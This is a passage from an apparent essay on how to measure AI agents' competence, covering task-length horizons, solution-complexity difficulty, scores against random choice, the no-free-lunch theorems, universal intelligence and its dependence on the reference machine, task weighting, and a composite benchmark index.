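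*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curve can't support that conclusion. Suppose that tasks of every length come in two equally common kinds. The agent never fails at the first kind, but has a 50% risk of failing at the second in each hour's worth of work. Overall, it succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks and 62.5% of two-hour tasks. The risk is constant within every task, but it seems to fall from 25% in the first hour to about 17% in the second because most of the agent's successes on long tasks come from the easy kind.

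Constant, falling and rising risks can all produce the same curve whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

Repeated runs contain the missing information. With a constant risk, completing a one-hour task twice in a row is exactly as likely as completing a two-hour task once. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 62.5% of the time, which matches the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the risk rises during a task, two short runs are safer than one long one. Zhao writes this as

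chance that two runs both succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t

where k is 1 for a constant risk, more than 1 for a rising risk and less than 1 for a falling one.

Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model in METR's data. Comparing runs launched at different times, he found evidence of a rising risk for all five frontier models in the older suite and for three of the five models with suitable data in the newer one. But when he used only tasks that people had actually timed, the evidence disappeared for all ten frontier models in the newer suite.

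These results also rest on two assumptions that can't be checked with the data. The first is that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and the second is that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are a different kind of work, an apparent rise may mean only that difficulty grows faster than human time. Researchers could settle this by giving agents the same task at several lengths, several times each.

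### The simplest adequate solution

Human completion time can't measure the difficulty of a task that nobody has completed. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, has long argued for measuring difficulty by the complexity of the solution. He and a colleague introduced this approach in 1998 in the C-test, a test of letter series. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) gives the example of a, d, g, j, which continues with m and has a difficulty of 9. Another series, a, a, z, c, y, e, x, interleaves two simpler ones, continues with g and has a difficulty of 12.

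The number comes from the programs that could generate the series:

difficulty = smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of the steps it runs for)

The formula describes a blind search through programs, shortest first. Reaching a program n bits long takes about 2ⁿ tries, and each program tried has to be run for a while. A 12-bit program that runs for 256 steps has a difficulty of 12 + 8 = 20, which corresponds to a search of about a million steps, and each extra bit doubles the search. People who took the C-test did worse on series with higher difficulty, and their results correlated with their scores on an IQ test.

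A fair series must also have only one reasonable continuation. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter could be c, if the nth letter appears n times, or d, if every letter after the first appears twice. The two rules are about equally simple, so the C-test excludes this series.

In a letter series, the program that generates the task is also its solution. Most tasks aren't like that. A maze can be enormously complicated, but a short rule, "keep your right hand on the wall", leads out of many mazes. Hernández-Orallo therefore bases difficulty on the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions:

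difficulty of a task = length of the shortest policy with an expected result of at least 1 − ε

Results run from 0 to 1, and ε is how far below 1 an acceptable result may be. The evaluator can add the logarithm of the number of computing steps, as in the C-test.

The choice of ε can matter a great deal. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) discusses a test in which a dolphin named Talon had to choose the panel with fewer dots. A program that counts the dots would be right every time. One that checks ten random points is right about 75% of the time, and one that checks a single point about 57%. If 70% is good enough, the ten-point program is adequate. The panels must also vary from trial to trial, since otherwise "choose the left one" would be a perfect policy.

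Under this definition, no agent can succeed at a task whose difficulty exceeds the length of the agent's own program. If one did, its program would be a shorter solution, and the task's difficulty would be lower. This limit is of little use for a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters, because its program is so long.

A bigger problem, which Chollet's measure shares, is that the shortest solution is hard to find. For a program only 15 symbols long, one calculation for the original C-test required running more than two trillion programs. The measured difficulty also depends on the programming language, since letter series count as easier in a language with a built-in command for "next letter".

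### A C-test based on language models

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, replaces the programming language with a language model, which he calls the reference machine, and the programs with hints in plain English. For the series H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, a good hint is "chemical elements", because the terms are the elements' initials.

The cost of a hint in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the reference machine gives to those words after reading the visible terms. Difficulty is then

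cost of the cheapest hint that works + log₂ of the tokens the machine uses

A hint works if the reference machine continues the series correctly with its help. If the smallest hint that works is 30 bits and the machine uses 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 30 + log₂(1,024) = 40 bits. An obvious series needs no hint, so its difficulty is just the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens used.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash invented 151 patterns for the test. Of these, 107 produced the same series reliably, and 71 of those had no rival explanation of similar complexity. The reference machine, a small model named Qwen3-14B, could continue 51 of the 71 with a hint. Twelve models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, then had to supply the next five terms without a hint.

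Success fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79 across all the models. Hernández-Orallo defined each model's ability as the difficulty at which its fitted success rate was 50%. Ability correlated at 0.76 with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index for the ten models that had them. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an ability of about 160 bits, while the hardest series had a difficulty of 380 bits. A small model had therefore helped to certify and grade questions well beyond the ability of a much stronger one.

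However, simpler measures predicted success almost as well. The improbability of the visible terms under the reference machine correlated with success at −0.68, and the cost of the hint without the token count correlated at −0.78, so the computing time in the formula added very little. The search for hints can also miss one with a lower cost, in which case the series is easier than labelled.

The number of bits also depends on the reference machine. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls to one third at 190 bits with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, but at 283 bits with the smaller Qwen3-8B, which often couldn't use the hints that took fewer bits. An ability in bits therefore has a definite meaning only when the evaluator names the machine. The method avoids comparing the agents under test, but it relies on another agent to measure difficulty.

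### Scoring against random choice

The third yardstick needs neither human timings nor a search for short programs. The forum user levin (2018), in *A universal score for optimizers*, proposes to score an agent by how rarely a random action would do as well:

score = −log₂(actions at least as good as the agent's ÷ all possible actions)

If only 1 action in 1,024 is at least as good as the one the agent chose, the agent scores 10 bits. Moving from the top 10% of actions to the top 1% adds about 3.3 bits, as does moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. The evaluator has to know what the agent wants in order to tell which actions are at least as good. Yudkowsky's measure, which he discussed with Hanson, also uses bits but counts possible outcomes instead of actions.

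A single score can still be due to luck, because an agent that chooses at random scores 10 bits or more about once in 1,024 tries. High scores are also hard to measure. An evaluator can estimate a score of 10 bits by trying several thousand random actions, but at 40 bits a random action would almost never do as well as the agent's. The post suggests using a stronger agent to find good actions and correcting for the biased sample, but that would again require another agent.

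The post raises the paradox that an agent can keep increasing its score by repeating one mediocre idea. Suppose an agent picks a number from 1 to 10 and receives that many points. If it picks 8, three of the ten choices are at least as good, so it earns 1.7 bits. If it plays twice and picks 8 both times, only 15 of the 100 possible pairs give at least as many points, so it earns 2.7 bits for the two rounds together. After four rounds of picking 8, it has 4.3 bits.

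In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy proposed comparing the agent with random programs instead of random actions. Suppose coin flips determine each bit of the program. If "always pick 9" takes 12 bits to write, it comes up once in 4,096 tries, however many rounds the game has. It also beats the agent, so the agent can never score more than 12 bits. This fix brings the third yardstick close to the second, because the limit on the agent's score is now the length of the shortest program that does at least as well. That limit therefore also depends on the programming language.

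Kosoy added that in an environment with chance events, the evaluator should count policies, which can respond to what happens, rather than fixed sequences of actions.

Alex Mennen raised two other objections. One is that the score depends on how the evaluator lists the actions. If an agent finds the one good action out of eight, it scores 3 bits. If the evaluator merges the seven bad actions into a single action, "anything else", the same choice scores 1 bit. The post's author agreed and had no solid solution. Kosoy's repair helps because splitting an action into many versions need not change which short programs exist.

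Mennen's second objection is that the score does not reflect how much better one action is than another. If one agent picks 0.9 from the values 0, 0.9 and 1, and another picks 0.1 from the values 0, 0.1 and 1, both earn about 0.6 bits, although the first falls only 0.1 short of the best value and the second falls 0.9 short. The author replied that, without chance events, only the order of preferences has meaning. Mennen answered that real agents have incomplete information, so the first agent could have made a small error of judgement where the second must have made a large one. Mennen has the better case for most practical evaluations, since an employer cares how bad a mistake is. Comparing agents with random programs does not solve this problem, because the score still counts only which alternatives are at least as good.

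The score also ignores how hard it is to find a good action. Naming the largest whole number up to 1,024 earns 10 bits, the same as finding a chess move that only one in 1,024 random movers would match. The author acknowledged this too, and suggested that the length of a proof that an action is good might help measure this difficulty.

### Where the yardsticks disagree

The same task can look easy on one yardstick and extremely hard on another:

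| Task | Human time | Shortest adequate program | Score for success against random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the largest whole number up to 1,024 | seconds | very short | 10 bits |
| Copy out a 300-page book | days | very short | millions of bits |
| Tell which of two photographs shows a friend | about a second | long | 1 bit |

METR would not count copying the book as a long task, because a hundred people could each copy three pages. Its suite contains only work that can't be split so easily, which removes many of the cases where human time would be most misleading. The photographs are a harder case, because the task would be much more difficult for a machine without people's knack for faces than its human time suggests.

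Human time is the best of the three measures for employers and forecasters, who need units they understand, as long as people can do the tasks and the tasks resemble the work in question. Solution complexity suits tests for systems that may surpass their examiners, because the examiner can start from a solution and build the problem around it. So far, examiners can do this for letter series but not for work such as repairing a large program. Random choice works best in small games with a definite list of actions, or as a baseline that any competent agent should beat.

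An evaluator can check an outside measure of difficulty by estimating difficulties from agents' results and plotting them against it, as Nguyen and Fithian did. If the estimated difficulties rise steadily with the measure, its units are a reasonable way to express ability. If they are flat or widely scattered, it is better to report the ability estimated from the results. The check covers only tasks that some agents can already do, so an evaluator making a claim about harder tasks has to assume that the pattern continues.

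## What the no-free-lunch theorems imply for a general score

A general score needs a weight for every task. The no-free-lunch theorems show that all agents get the same score if every possible task counts equally, so an evaluator can't use equal weights to avoid choosing. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the best-known version in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns search problems, in which an agent looks for a good option by trying options one at a time. Some researchers have since argued that these theorems make general competence impossible.

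### Three closed boxes

Suppose there are three boxes in a row, each containing a 0 or a 1, and an agent wants to find a 1 by opening as few boxes as possible. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. If no box contains a 1, the evaluator counts four openings. The table compares two orders of opening.

| Contents (left, middle, right) | Openings in the order left, middle, right | Openings in the order middle, right, left |
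|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.875** | **1.875** |

Every other order has the same average. The first box the agent opens contains a 1 in four of the eight fillings. The second contains a 1 in two of the remaining four, and the third contains a 1 in one of the remaining two. The last filling has no 1 and counts as 4. The average is therefore (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 8 = 1.875. No order is better because a 0 in one box gives no information about the others.

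Two orders with equal averages can still differ. When only the left box contains a 1, the first order beats the second by two openings, but it never loses to the second by more than one. Someone who wanted to avoid falling far behind a rival might therefore prefer the first order. Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head distinction. It doesn't produce a ranking here, because by the same standard middle-right-left beats right-left-middle, which beats left-middle-right.

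### The theorem and its conditions

In the general case, the agent faces a finite set X of options, each with a value from a finite set Y. A problem is a function f that gives every option a value. If |X| and |Y| are the sizes of the sets, there are |Y|^|X| possible problems, which for the boxes is 2³ = 8. Let d be the sequence of values that an agent sees in its first m tries. The theorem is that, for any two search methods a and b,

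Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where both sums run over all possible problems f. Every sequence of values is therefore equally common for both methods, so any score calculated from the sequence has the same average.

The proof uses the same kind of counting as the box example. An agent whose method makes no random choices sees a particular sequence of m values only if the options it tries have exactly those values. The other |X| − m options can have any values, so the sequence appears in |Y|^(|X| − m) problems, whichever such method the agent uses. In the box example, an agent sees a 0 and then a 1 in exactly two fillings. A method that makes random choices is a mixture of methods that don't, so its average is the same.

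The theorem has four conditions:

- The sets of options and values are finite.
- Trying the same option again doesn't count as a new try.
- The score depends only on the values the agent sees, so computing time, for example, doesn't count.
- Every possible problem has the same weight.

Under these conditions, a method that always moves uphill is no better at finding a peak than one that always moves downhill, and neither is better than choosing at random.

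### When some problems are more likely

The tie can disappear once the problems have unequal weights. Suppose the left, middle and right boxes contain a 1 with independent chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the chances that the first, second and third boxes the agent opens contain a 0. The agent always opens one box, and continues only after finding a 0, so

average openings = 1 + q₁ + q₁q₂ + q₁q₂q₃

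The best order starts with the left box and needs 1 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.045 = 1.195 openings. The worst starts with the right box and needs 1 + 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.045 = 2.395.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes performance in general as the same weighted average as the formula for a score, with the agent's result on each problem weighted by the probability of that problem. An agent does well if it is good at the problems that are likely to come up, which Wolpert calls being aligned with them.

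To gain an advantage, an agent must know which problems are likelier, not just that some are. Suppose it knows that the three chances are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but not which box has which. If all six arrangements are equally likely, every order needs 1.742 openings on average, so the orders tie again. Wolpert and Macready make the same point about practical problems. Most have some structure, but this is a reason to prefer one method only if someone knows the structure and has built it into the method.

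The tie can therefore survive unequal weights. Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They start with sets of equally likely problems, where the tie holds for every score of this kind if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging the values in any problem gives another problem in the set. The three fillings with exactly one 1 form such a set, and every order needs two openings on average. Without the filling 0, 0, 1, the set is no longer closed, and going from left to right takes 1.5 openings on average, while going from right to left takes 2.5.

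When problems have different probabilities, the condition is block uniformity. A block contains all the problems that have the same values in different positions, such as the three fillings with one 1. Problems in the same block must be equally likely, but one block can be more likely than another. The condition holds for the agent that doesn't know which box has which chance. The fillings 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 each have a probability of 4.5%, and the other six have about 15.2% each.

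Few sets of problems meet the condition. With three boxes, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of fillings are closed under permutation, and with four boxes only 31 of 65,535 are. Igel and Toussaint also show that sets with realistic restrictions often don't meet it. For example, neighbouring oven temperatures usually have fairly similar values for a cake. If neighbouring options have fairly similar values in every problem in a set, rearranging the values at random would produce problems outside the set.

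Almost any choice of weights therefore favours some agents over others. But the theorems give no reason to prefer those weights to the opposite ones. If the boxes had chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 instead, the best and worst orders would swap places. Wolpert and Macready show that also averaging over all possible probability distributions restores the tie.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

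Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, comes with a specific choice of weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted to compare people, dogs, flies and robots without defining the scale by the average of some population, as IQ tests do. They acknowledged that how to weight performance in different areas is a fundamental problem. Their solution was to give simple environments more weight:

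intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator decides how much early and late rewards count. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment on a chosen reference machine, which can run any program. Program length, which Hernández-Orallo uses to measure a task's difficulty, here determines the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment counts about a million times as much as a 30-bit one.

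Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that longer programs pose harder questions and so arguably deserve more weight. Legg and Hutter's weights favour shorter programs, so a few lucky actions in simple environments can count for more than good decisions in very difficult ones. Hibbard also gives a reason to favour shorter programs, since random coin flips are more likely to produce a short program than a long one. The weights are therefore easier to defend as guesses about how often an environment occurs than as judgements of how much success in it shows about an agent's competence.

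When simpler problems are given more weight, some search methods do better than others, but perhaps only slightly. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) proved in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that this difference exists, but also that, under weak assumptions, no method a computer can run does much better than random search. An agent that searches well in practice must therefore rely on more specific knowledge than a general preference for simple patterns.

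### A tie among finite environments

Hibbard also considered finite environments. Each has a fixed number of states, and each action moves it to another state and gives the agent an observation and a reward. Environments with the same number of states have equal weight, and none can return to a state it has already left. Every agent then scores exactly the average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1.

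This is because any environment that gives a reward of 0 for a particular action in a particular state has a counterpart that gives 1 instead but is otherwise identical. The agent can visit the state only once, so it behaves identically in both environments until it receives the reward. Every environment that rewards the agent at that point thus has an equally weighted counterpart that doesn't.

The theorem needs the condition that states never repeat, because an agent that could return to an earlier state could remember which action was rewarded there, repeat it, and do better than an agent that forgot. Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets this condition because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from ever returning to exactly the same state. People still learn, because new situations resemble old ones. Weighting all environments equally removes the advantage of noticing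 this, since for every environment where similar situations have similar results, there are others where they don't.

Hibbard therefore proposed generating the environments with short programs in an ordinary programming language that includes arithmetic. Such programs tend to respond to similar actions in similar ways, as the physical world does. He also set a minimum program length so that a few trivial environments couldn't dominate the score. The design is sensible, but an evaluator still has to choose the language and the length limits.

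### How the reference machine can change the ranking

Legg and Hutter's weights also depend on the choice of reference machine, because that choice affects the length of the shortest program. These lengths are exponents in the formula, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. A standard defence is that switching machines changes program lengths by no more than some constant, but this still allows large changes in the weights.

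Hibbard proved that an evaluator can choose a machine that gives half the weight to any one environment they like. An evaluator who likes chess could choose a machine on which the one-bit program "1" starts a game of chess and every other program has to begin with eleven zeros. All other environments together then have a weight of at most 1/2,048. A chess program that gets 0.9 at chess and nothing anywhere else scores 0.45 overall, while an agent that gets 0.6 at chess and is perfect at everything else scores at most 0.3005.

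AIXI gets the maximum score on Legg and Hutter's measure when the agent and the measure use the same reference machine, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can score near the bottom when they use different ones. AIXI is an idealised learner that no real computer could run. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

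Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment that never rewards an agent that goes left first and gives full reward forever to any other agent. An evaluator can choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that goes right first scores at least 0.999.

The evaluator can also choose a machine that gives a particular agent a score as close to the maximum as they like. This is possible for any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing. The machine puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent being tested acts exactly like the chosen agent, and stops all rewards as soon as the agent being tested does anything else.

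Using the partial ordering of agents, which needs no weights, doesn't avoid the problem. Leike and Hutter prove that it ranks no agent above any other when the tasks include every environment that a computer could generate. If one agent does better than another in some environment, a different environment rewards the second agent for acting as it does and punishes the first for acting differently.

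Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would let an evaluator rule out these rigged ones. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but showed that the ranking he was looking for doesn't exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines that can run a standard machine's programs with little extra code, and vice versa. Someone would then have to choose the standard machine, and the limit on extra code would have to be very strict. One of Leike and Hutter's rigged machines needs only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs, yet it gives ordinary environments only about a thousandth of the weight.

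### Whether the theorems rule out general competence

Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, attributes the argument against general intelligence to a 2009 paper by Edmonds. The argument is that if every problem in a block is equally likely, no method is better than any other on average, so no agent can be better in general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses the theorem against definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that cover anything a computer could do. It also rejects definitions that cover only what people can do, because these aren't general.

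The theorem doesn't strictly apply to everything a computer could do, because there are infinitely many programs and no probability distribution can give them all the same positive probability. Leike and Hutter's results support the claim better, because every agent has an environment in which it fails badly. But we call a doctor a general practitioner even though no doctor can treat every conceivable disease, and a definition of general competence can likewise leave out environments designed to defeat the agent.

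The argument's main weakness is that it weights all problems equally, which makes the average depend almost entirely on problems without any pattern. There are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 zeros and ones, but fewer than 2⁵⁰ programs shorter than 50 bits, so such programs can produce fewer than one in a quadrillion of these sequences. A test that gave every sequence equal weight would mostly measure how well agents predict noise. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, objects that an AGI has to do well only in our universe, which has a great deal of structure.

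The argument would also rule out specialised competence. Wolpert uses two professors who design search methods to illustrate a version of the theorem for learning from examples. Smith's methods have usually beaten Jones's, but if all possible worlds have equal weight, Smith is no more likely to keep winning than Jones is to start winning. By the same reasoning, a surgeon's thousand successful operations would be no evidence about the next one. Anyone who trusts a track record has rejected equal weights, and can't consistently rely on them to deny that some agents are more competent in general.

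Wolpert agrees that the theorems aren't a recommendation to use equal weights, and treats them as a way to expose assumptions. For example, scientists generally trust a method that has done well on new data, and contests with hidden test questions depend on that trust. But nobody has stated mathematically what the world must be like for that trust to be justified. This gap in the theory affects a score for a single skill as much as a general one.

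Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, look for the real limits on generality in an agent's limited capacity. They studied simulated agents on a grid of nine squares, where a goal could appear in either of two places. An agent with too little capacity to represent its situation specialised in one goal if that goal was easier to reach or appeared more often, and otherwise divided its efforts between the two. But one bit of information was almost enough for an agent to handle goals on opposite edges. Such a trade-off can disappear as an agent's capacity grows, whereas the tie in the no-free-lunch theorems holds for agents of any capacity.

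### How much depends on the weights

The weaker claim that general competence always depends on a choice of weights is much harder to avoid. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that calling an agent generally intelligent has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, their probabilities, the performance measure and the available resources. The probabilities matter because an agent that does well on one task and badly on another will score high if all the weight is on the first task and low if it is all on the second.

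This shows that changing the weights can change the verdict, but not that reasonable weights would. Majumdar also writes that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can overturn a verdict of generality, but the theorem doesn't support that. Suppose an agent counts as general if it succeeds on at least 95% of tasks by weight, and it succeeds on 99%. To overturn the verdict, an observer would have to move more than 4% of the total weight from tasks the agent can do to tasks it can't. Small changes can overturn the verdict only when the agent is close to the threshold.

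A comparison between two agents can be robust in the same way. In the earlier example of repairs and research, agent B scores higher than agent A whenever repairs get less than four sevenths of the weight. Observers who disagree about the exact weight but all put it below half can therefore agree that B is more competent. They can also give a range for each agent without choosing any weights, since every weighted average of A's results lies between 30% and 90%, and every weighted average of B's lies between 60% and 70%.

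The disagreement is then about where the weights should come from. Hibbard and AISafety.info base them on the structure of the world. This excludes many tests, such as those made almost entirely of noise and environments that punish an agent forever for moving left first. But the laws of physics are the same in a repair shop and a laboratory, so they can't determine how much repairs should count relative to research.

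Hernández-Orallo suggests a more specific rule, which he calls policy-general intelligence. At each level of difficulty, every possible solution is equally likely to be the one a task requires, and the score combines the results from a range of difficulties. Under this rule, some agents can be better than others in general. The rule spreads the weight over many kinds of solution, so nobody can favour an agent by concentrating on one environment. But it doesn't settle how much each level of difficulty should count. Hernández-Orallo (2018) notes in *I.G.* that even if equal steps in difficulty get equal weight, the result changes when the evaluator switches to a logarithmic scale.

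The other view is that weights should reflect what the observer cares about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but it starts with a lot of knowledge about the environment its passengers are in. Someone choosing a car has no reason to care about the other environments, however simple their programs are.

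### How often a task occurs and how much it matters

These two views are partly about different things. How often a task occurs is a fact about some part of the world, while how much it matters depends on someone's values. If p(t) is the frequency of task t and v(t) is its importance, the weight is their product:

score(a) = Σ p(t) · v(t) · S(a, t, c\*, h\*) ÷ Σ p(t) · v(t)

Suppose a pharmacy wants a program to check prescriptions. Of every 1,000 prescriptions, 990 are routine and 10 contain a dangerous combination of drugs. The staff consider it 200 times as important to handle a dangerous prescription correctly as a routine one.

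| Program | Routine prescriptions | Dangerous prescriptions | Weighted by frequency | Weighted by frequency and importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99% | 50% | 98.5% | 66.2% |
| Q | 95% | 90% | 95.0% | 91.7% |

P makes fewer mistakes overall, but Q makes far fewer of the mistakes that matter. A plain success rate on a realistic sample of prescriptions would favour P. It would look objective because the sample reflects how often each kind of prescription occurs, but it treats every prescription as equally important.

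Unequal importance can also break the tie in the no-free-lunch theorems, even when all problems are equally probable. Suppose all eight fillings of the boxes are equally common, but a quick search matters ten times as much when only the left box contains a 1. Opening the boxes from left to right then takes a weighted average of 1.41 openings, while the order middle, right, left takes 2.47.

The pharmacy can estimate the frequencies by counting prescriptions, but it has to use its own. A hospital that treats many elderly patients may see far more dangerous combinations, and should give them more weight even if its staff have the same values. Frequencies can also change once the program is in use, for example if doctors become less careful because they expect it to catch their mistakes.

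Counting can't determine how much a dangerous prescription matters. Evidence about the harm it causes is relevant, but people still have to weigh that harm against the delay and expense of mistakes with routine prescriptions. They may not need an exact figure, since staff who disagree about whether a dangerous prescription matters 50 or 500 times as much as a routine one would still choose the same program. On every 1,000 prescriptions, P handles 39.6 more routine ones correctly than Q, and Q handles 4 more dangerous ones correctly than P, so Q is the better choice for anyone who puts the figure above 9.9.

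## What one number keeps and what it loses

As with the pharmacy's two programs, the choice between agents A and B depends on which side of a switching point the weights fall. If repairs carry a share w of the weight and research carries the rest,

A's score = 90w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 60w

B's score = 60w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 10w

A's lead is 70w − 40 points, which is positive only when w is more than 4/7, or about 57%.

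Suppose the agents' users agree that repairs deserve between 40% and 70% of the weight. Across that range, A's score rises from 54% to 72% and B's falls from 66% to 63%, so A goes from 12 points behind to 9 points ahead. The users can't choose between the agents until they decide whether repairs deserve more than 57% of the weight, because A leads only above that point.

Reporting the range of one agent's lead over another is better than comparing their separate ranges. Suppose agent D succeeds at 85% of repairs and 25% of research tasks, which puts it exactly 5 points behind A at every weight. With repairs at 40% to 70% of the weight, D scores between 49% and 67%. This overlaps with A's range only because both scores rise as repairs gain weight.

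A dominates D, because it does better on both kinds of task. An agent that doesn't dominate another can still beat it under every reasonable weighting. Suppose there are three kinds of task, each of which must carry at least 20% of the weight, and one agent is 10 points ahead on each of two kinds and 5 points behind on the third. Its lead is smallest when the third kind carries the maximum 60% of the weight, and even then it leads by 1 point.

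### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The index is a weighted average of nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the weights and the number of tasks:

| Category | Test | Tasks | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 91 | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
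| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (automating business software) | 657 | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 100 | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 132 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 66 | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 70 | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
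| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics questions) | 40 | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| General | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Each category has a quarter of the weight, but one CritPt question counts as much as 50 AA-Omniscience questions. A test's weight also matters less when its scores barely separate the models. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis has to convert before averaging it with percentages. If the conversion put every model between 50 and 52, the test would hardly affect the ranking despite its 15% weight.

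Claude Opus 5.5 came first on the index with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57, but six different models each lead at least one test. Opus is 4 points ahead of Astra on FrontierCode and 4 behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, so moving 12.5% of the index's total weight from the coding test to the science test would erase its one-point lead. The index also leaves out cost. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, while Opus cost $10.04 per task.

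The new version also changed the apparent distance between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. In version 4.3 the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5 the best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 and was 12 points behind. Most of that gap comes from four tests that Artificial Analysis had just added or revised:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the 12-point gap |
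|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 points or more |
| HLE-Diamond (revised) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (revised) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

If these percentages enter the average unchanged, the four tests account for at least 11 of the 12 points. The other five carry half the weight but add at most one point, partly because Kimi leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis also removed three tests and changed the weights at the same time, so we can't tell from the two totals how much each change contributed.

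Removing easy questions from a test can make the gap between two models look larger. CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. If Opus and Kimi would always solve those 30, their scores on the full set would be 78% and 69%, a gap of 9 points instead of 16. Leaving out such questions is still sensible because they can't separate the leading models.

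The size of the gap also depends on which models count as open. Kimi's developer had not yet released the K3.1 Pro weights when the index came out. The best models with released weights scored 32, which is 26 points behind Opus.

### Whether performance has one dimension

The choice of tests and weights would matter much less if agents that are better at one thing were also better at everything else. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. In one, each benchmark measures an ability unrelated to the others. In the other, a single general ability explains all the agreement between benchmarks.

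The psychologist Charles Spearman raised this question about people in 1904. He noticed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, a single hidden quantity that would account for the pattern. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the best single summary of them captures a share of the variation equal to

(1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K

With 12 unrelated tests, this share is only 8%. If they correlate at 0.79, it is 81%.

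In two recent analyses, a single number captured most of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, using results from Artificial Analysis. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the best single summary captured 79% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, though its data also come from Artificial Analysis. For people, a single summary usually captures 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

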